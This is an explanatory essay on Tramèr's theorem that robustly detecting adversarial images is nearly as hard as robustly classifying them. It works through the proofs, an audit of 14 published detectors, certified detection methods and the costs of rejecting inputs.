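Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacked images is not much easier than classifying them correctly if the system has to withstand every attack within a limit. This is true even though a system can flag an attacked image and still mislabel it. Anyone with a detector that withstands every attack up to some distance can build a classifier that does so up to half that distance, although the classifier would be too slow to use.

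### Robust risk, with and without detection

The robust risk of a classifier f at distance d is

the share of images x for which some x̂ within distance d of x has f(x̂) ≠ y

where y is the correct label of x. The clean image counts as one of the x̂, so a mistake on it also adds to the risk.

For Tramèr, a detector is a whole system that outputs either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. Its robust risk with detection is

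the share of images x for which f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ within distance d of x has f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}

Rejecting a manipulated image counts as a success, but rejecting a clean one counts as a failure, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would have a perfect score. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus the risk of failure.

Suppose a system mislabels 4 of 100 clean images and rejects 6 others. An attacker can alter 15 of the remaining 90, within the allowed limit, so that the system mislabels them and the detector doesn't reject them. The robust risk with detection is then 25% (4 + 6 + 15 images out of 100). The risk stays at 25% even if the detector catches 99% of attacks on those 15 images, because the attacker needs only one that works for each image.

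### From a detector to a slow classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust risk with detection of β at distance d. Tramèr builds a classifier from it in three steps:

1. Give the input to the detector. If it outputs a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within d/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

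To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at distance d on a clean image x, and an attacker changes x to x̂, which is at most d/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right because x̂ is within d of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search always finds an image the detector accepts, because it accepts x, which is within d/2 of x̂.

The search might find another image, x′, before it finds x. Both x and x′ are within d/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality x′ is at most d from x. The detector accepts x′ and is robust up to d, so it gives x′ the right label. The classifier can therefore fail at distance d/2 only on images where the detector fails at distance d, and its robust risk is at most β. The classifier's accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the detector's, since it copies every label the detector gives.

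In a one-pixel example, clean images of class A have a brightness of 0.2 and those of class B have 0.8. The detector outputs A up to 0.3 and B from 0.7, and it rejects everything in between. It is robust at d = 0.4, because an attacker who starts at 0.2 can reach at most 0.6, which the detector still rejects.

If the attacker moves the pixel from 0.2 to 0.4, half that distance, the detector rejects the image, so the classifier searches from 0.2 to 0.6. The only accepted images in that range lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and all are labelled A. If the attacker moves the pixel to 0.5 instead, the classifier searches from 0.3 to 0.7 and finds one accepted image from each class, so it may choose the wrong class.

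Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But choosing the nearer codeword recovers the message if only one digit flipped, not if two did.

### From a classifier to a slow detector

Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier with a robust risk of β at distance d/2 into a detector whose robust risk with detection is at most β at distance d. The defender searches all images within d/2 of the input and rejects the input if the classifier labels any of them differently from the input.

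Suppose the detector accepted an attacked image x̂ with a wrong label, at most d from the clean image x. The classifier would then give the same wrong label to every image within d/2 of x̂. That includes the midpoint between x and x̂, which is also within d/2 of x, so the classifier would fail on x at distance d/2.

Building a detector from a classifier in this way lowers accuracy on clean images. In the one-pixel example, a classifier that outputs A below 0.5 and B above it produces the detector described above, with d/2 = 0.2. The classifier correctly labels a clean image of class A with a brightness of 0.35, but the detector rejects it as too close to the boundary. In general, the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 60.6% of clean photographs correctly, but its accuracy under attack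 at 2/255 was 31.5%, so a detector built from it for a limit of 4/255 would label at most 31.5% of clean photographs correctly.

### Why a flagged image can still have the wrong label

The code also shows that an error can be detected even when it can't be corrected. If noise turns 000 into 011, the receiver can tell there is an error but will wrongly correct it to 111, the nearest codeword. Similarly, an attack at a distance between d/2 and d from the original image can be detected but still misclassified, because the theorem does not guarantee a correct label at that distance.

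The theorem also assumes a detector that withstands every change within the limit. On MNIST, feature squeezing to one bit per pixel detected all the successful JSMA attacks, but the classifier still mislabelled about half of all the attacked images after squeezing. This does not contradict Tramèr's theorem, because JSMA tries only a tiny part of the possible changes.

Finally, the classifier in the theorem is a new one, separate from the network that the detector protects, and it needs an unlimited search for a nearby image that the detector accepts. For a deep network, nobody knows how to solve this optimisation problem reliably.

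### Sparse changes and patches

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of changed pixels. If x and x̂ differ in three pixels, and x̂ and x′ differ in three, then x and x′ differ in at most six. So if a detector withstands any change of k pixels, there exists a classifier that withstands any change of k/2 pixels, rounded down.

The search is large even for k = 4. A 784-pixel digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and each pair can take 65,025 combinations of new values, which gives about 20 billion images. With JSMA's usual cap of 112 pixels, the classifier would have to search more than 10²⁰⁰ possible changes of up to 56 pixels.

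The theorem is still useful for judging claims. Suppose somebody announced a CIFAR-10 detector that achieved 90% robust accuracy with detection against all 40-pixel changes. That would imply that a classifier exists with 90% accuracy against all 20-pixel changes. The best network in Zhong and Liu's experiments reached 61.7%, and only against the two attacks they ran.

The proof does not cover adversarial patches, where the attacker can change everything inside one small block. Suppose x̂ differs from x in a 5 × 5 block in the top left corner, and x′ differs from x̂ in a 5 × 5 block in the bottom right. No block smaller than the whole image covers both changes, so a guarantee against small patches does not constrain the label of x′.

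Researchers who certify defences against patches treat the warning and the label as separate guarantees. *CrossCert* (2024) defines an image as certifiably detectable if every patched version that changes the label triggers a warning, and as certifiably recoverable if every patched version gets the same label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to many images that earlier methods could not certify, including some that the network mislabels even without a patch, for which the guarantee covers only the warning.

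### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. Many papers give a false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed, but not the robust accuracy with detection. In those cases he calculated a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean error + missed attacks + false positives)

The true figure may be higher, because the formula counts an image twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it when clean and the detector also flags it.

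A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a clean error of 5% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and it missed 19% of attacks with an L2 limit of 4. If these rates held for every attack, there would be a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 1 − (5% + 20% + 19%) = 56% at a limit of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

In all, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The exceptions were a statistical test by Roth and colleagues and a detector by Jha and colleagues that uses importance scores. The table gives some of the results:

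| Detector | Images and limit | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues (extra class) | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST, L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
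| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The second row cannot be a worst-case result. A limit of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could usually replace the first image with the second.

Either a detector with such a result is an accidental breakthrough in classification, or it has not been tested against a strong enough attack. Tramèr thinks the second is more likely, since most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later adaptive attacks broke several of them. Passing the check doesn't prove that a detector is robust, because a modest claim can also be wrong.

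The same check works for newer detectors. PASA, which measures how noise affects importance scores, caught 99.1% of PGD images on ImageNet with a limit of 8/255 and a target false-positive rate of 5%. If the underlying classifier mislabels a quarter of clean images, the formula implies that a classifier with 69% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best ImageNet classifier in the audit reached 55% at only 1/255. PASA's result is therefore very unlikely to hold for all attacks, and PASA did miss most BIM images with the same limit.

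### Whether slow classifiers are easier to build

The main objection to this argument is that the classifier it implies is extremely slow. If slow classifiers are much easier to make robust than fast ones, a strong detector would be less surprising.

Tramèr does not claim to disprove this, but he argues that training data limits robustness more than computing power does. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more data however much computing power it has. In practice, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones. The construction in the theorem needs no data beyond the detector's training data, and it uses extra computing power only after training, which probably helps less than unlimited power during training would.

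For some artificial tasks, a robust classifier exists but is too hard to compute. Tramèr considers these tasks a poor guide to classifying photographs, because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which implies that some efficient method must exist.

Later theory supports the objection for some tasks other than classification. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared detecting a manipulated input with mitigation, which means answering it correctly. They proved the two are equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, where an input can have many correct answers, they constructed an example in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, under certain cryptographic assumptions.

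In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that on some generative tasks a defence that computes more after seeing the input is stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. Their example relies on questions with several valid answers, so it does not show whether the same holds for image labels. Their setting also differs from Tramèr's in that the attacker can send any input, every party has limited computing power, and the defender succeeds if it flags attacks at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

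The experiments they cite give mixed results on whether extra computation helps. Zaremba and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, withstand many kinds of attack better if they compute for longer. But Croce and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on defences that do extra work on each input, such as purification, and found that none of the defences they tested did better than fixed models, and all were slower. The second result is closer to Tramèr's argument, which concerns classifiers.

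### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a proof that it withstands every attack within the limit on particular images. The objection about slow classifiers is stronger here, because a slow enough computer could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the limit. Even so, Tramèr found that the best certified results on CIFAR-10 closely matched the theorem. A certified classifier reached 39% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With both limits doubled, the classifier figure was 33% and the detector figure was 32%.

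That detector was a network with an extra "abstain" class. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, gave the network several such classes and reported a better balance between clean and certified accuracy. Adding the classes alone did not work well, so they changed the training to make the network use all of them.

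Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe a faster way to certify detection. They use the margin, which is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. The Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly a network's outputs can change. An attack has to use up the right label's lead before a wrong label can build one, so

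margin of attacked image ≤ √2 · L · (L2 size of the change) − margin of clean image

The defender doesn't know the clean image's margin, but that margin can't be negative. Rejecting every input with a margin below √2 · L · d therefore catches every successful attack up to size d. With L = 1 and d = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71.

The difficulty is that many clean images also have small margins. On a CIFAR-10 network built to have L = 1, full certification meant rejecting these shares of clean images:

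| L2 limit | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, so robust accuracy with detection is at most 41.5% at a limit of 0.5. That limit is equivalent to changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by just over two of the 255 brightness levels.

For ordinary networks there is no useful value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, one version of their method flagged 3.6% of clean images and all the BIM attacks with an L2 limit of 0.1. The proof covered 63% of the successful attacks, but a defender can't tell which rejections it covers, because checking requires the original image, which the defender doesn't have.

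### When rejecting an image has a cost

Robust accuracy with detection counts every rejection of a manipulated image as a success, even if the change is so small that a classifier could easily have labelled the image. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be misleading. CCAT, a network trained to have low confidence on attacked images, scored 75.5% on this measure on MNIST, with changes limited to 0.4 per pixel, and rejected only 1.8% of clean digits. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 per pixel was enough to trigger a rejection, so an attacker could make the system reject almost every digit with nearly invisible changes.

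Chen and colleagues therefore set two limits on the size of a change to an image. The system must label the image correctly after any change up to the smaller limit, and may reject it after a larger change, up to d. In their theorem for two classes, the system is an ordinary classifier modified to reject every input within a chosen distance of its decision boundary.

Suppose d is 8/255 and the classifier labels every clean image correctly. Suppose also that every clean image is at least 6/255 from the decision boundary, and that the system rejects any input within 2/255 of that boundary. After a change of less than 4/255, an image is still more than 2/255 from the boundary, so it keeps its correct label. A change of 8/255 can move the image across the boundary, but by at most 2/255, so the system rejects it. Without rejection, the same classifier could mislabel the image.

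With the best rejection distance, the theorem requires the original classifier to be robust up to the average of the two limits, which here is (4 + 8)/2 = 6. If the smaller limit is zero, the average is d/2, as in Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier. If the two limits are equal, rejection does not help. Chen and colleagues also prove that no other system can improve on their bound in the worst case.

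The earlier *Playing it Safe* (2019) found a similar trade-off in experiments on CIFAR-10. Rejecting inputs near the boundary reduced errors on attacked images but increased them on clean ones. When the rejection zone was narrow, the reduction was larger than the increase.

To apply the theorem, Chen and colleagues run ten steps of PGD on each input and reject it if the label changes. They set the search distance so that the system rejects about 5% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, with adaptive attacks up to 8/255, robust accuracy with detection was 57.1%. Rejecting low-confidence inputs instead gave 50.0% on a network with the same training. When rejecting images changed by up to 0.4/255 also counted as a failure, the new method still scored 57.1%, while CCAT fell from 27.7% to zero. The result also passes the audit's test, since the best classifier already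 reached 79% at 4/255.

Rejection can help much more if the attacker can move any distance, but only in certain directions. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies an attacker who can change an image's internal features by any amount within a random subspace. According to Chen and colleagues, it proves that classifiers without a reject option are vulnerable to this attacker, while a system that rejects inputs too far from any training example can resist. In the experiments, larger subspaces lowered accuracy under attack and usually increased rejections.

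Needless rejections can also be unavoidable for a system that learns from inputs as they arrive, some of them manipulated. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that, for any α between 0 and 1, an attacker can force at least about T^α wrong labels or T^(1−α) rejections of clean inputs over T rounds, even if the attacker chooses all the inputs in advance. With a million inputs and α = 1/2, that is about 1,000 wrong labels or 1,000 needless rejections, ignoring constant factors.
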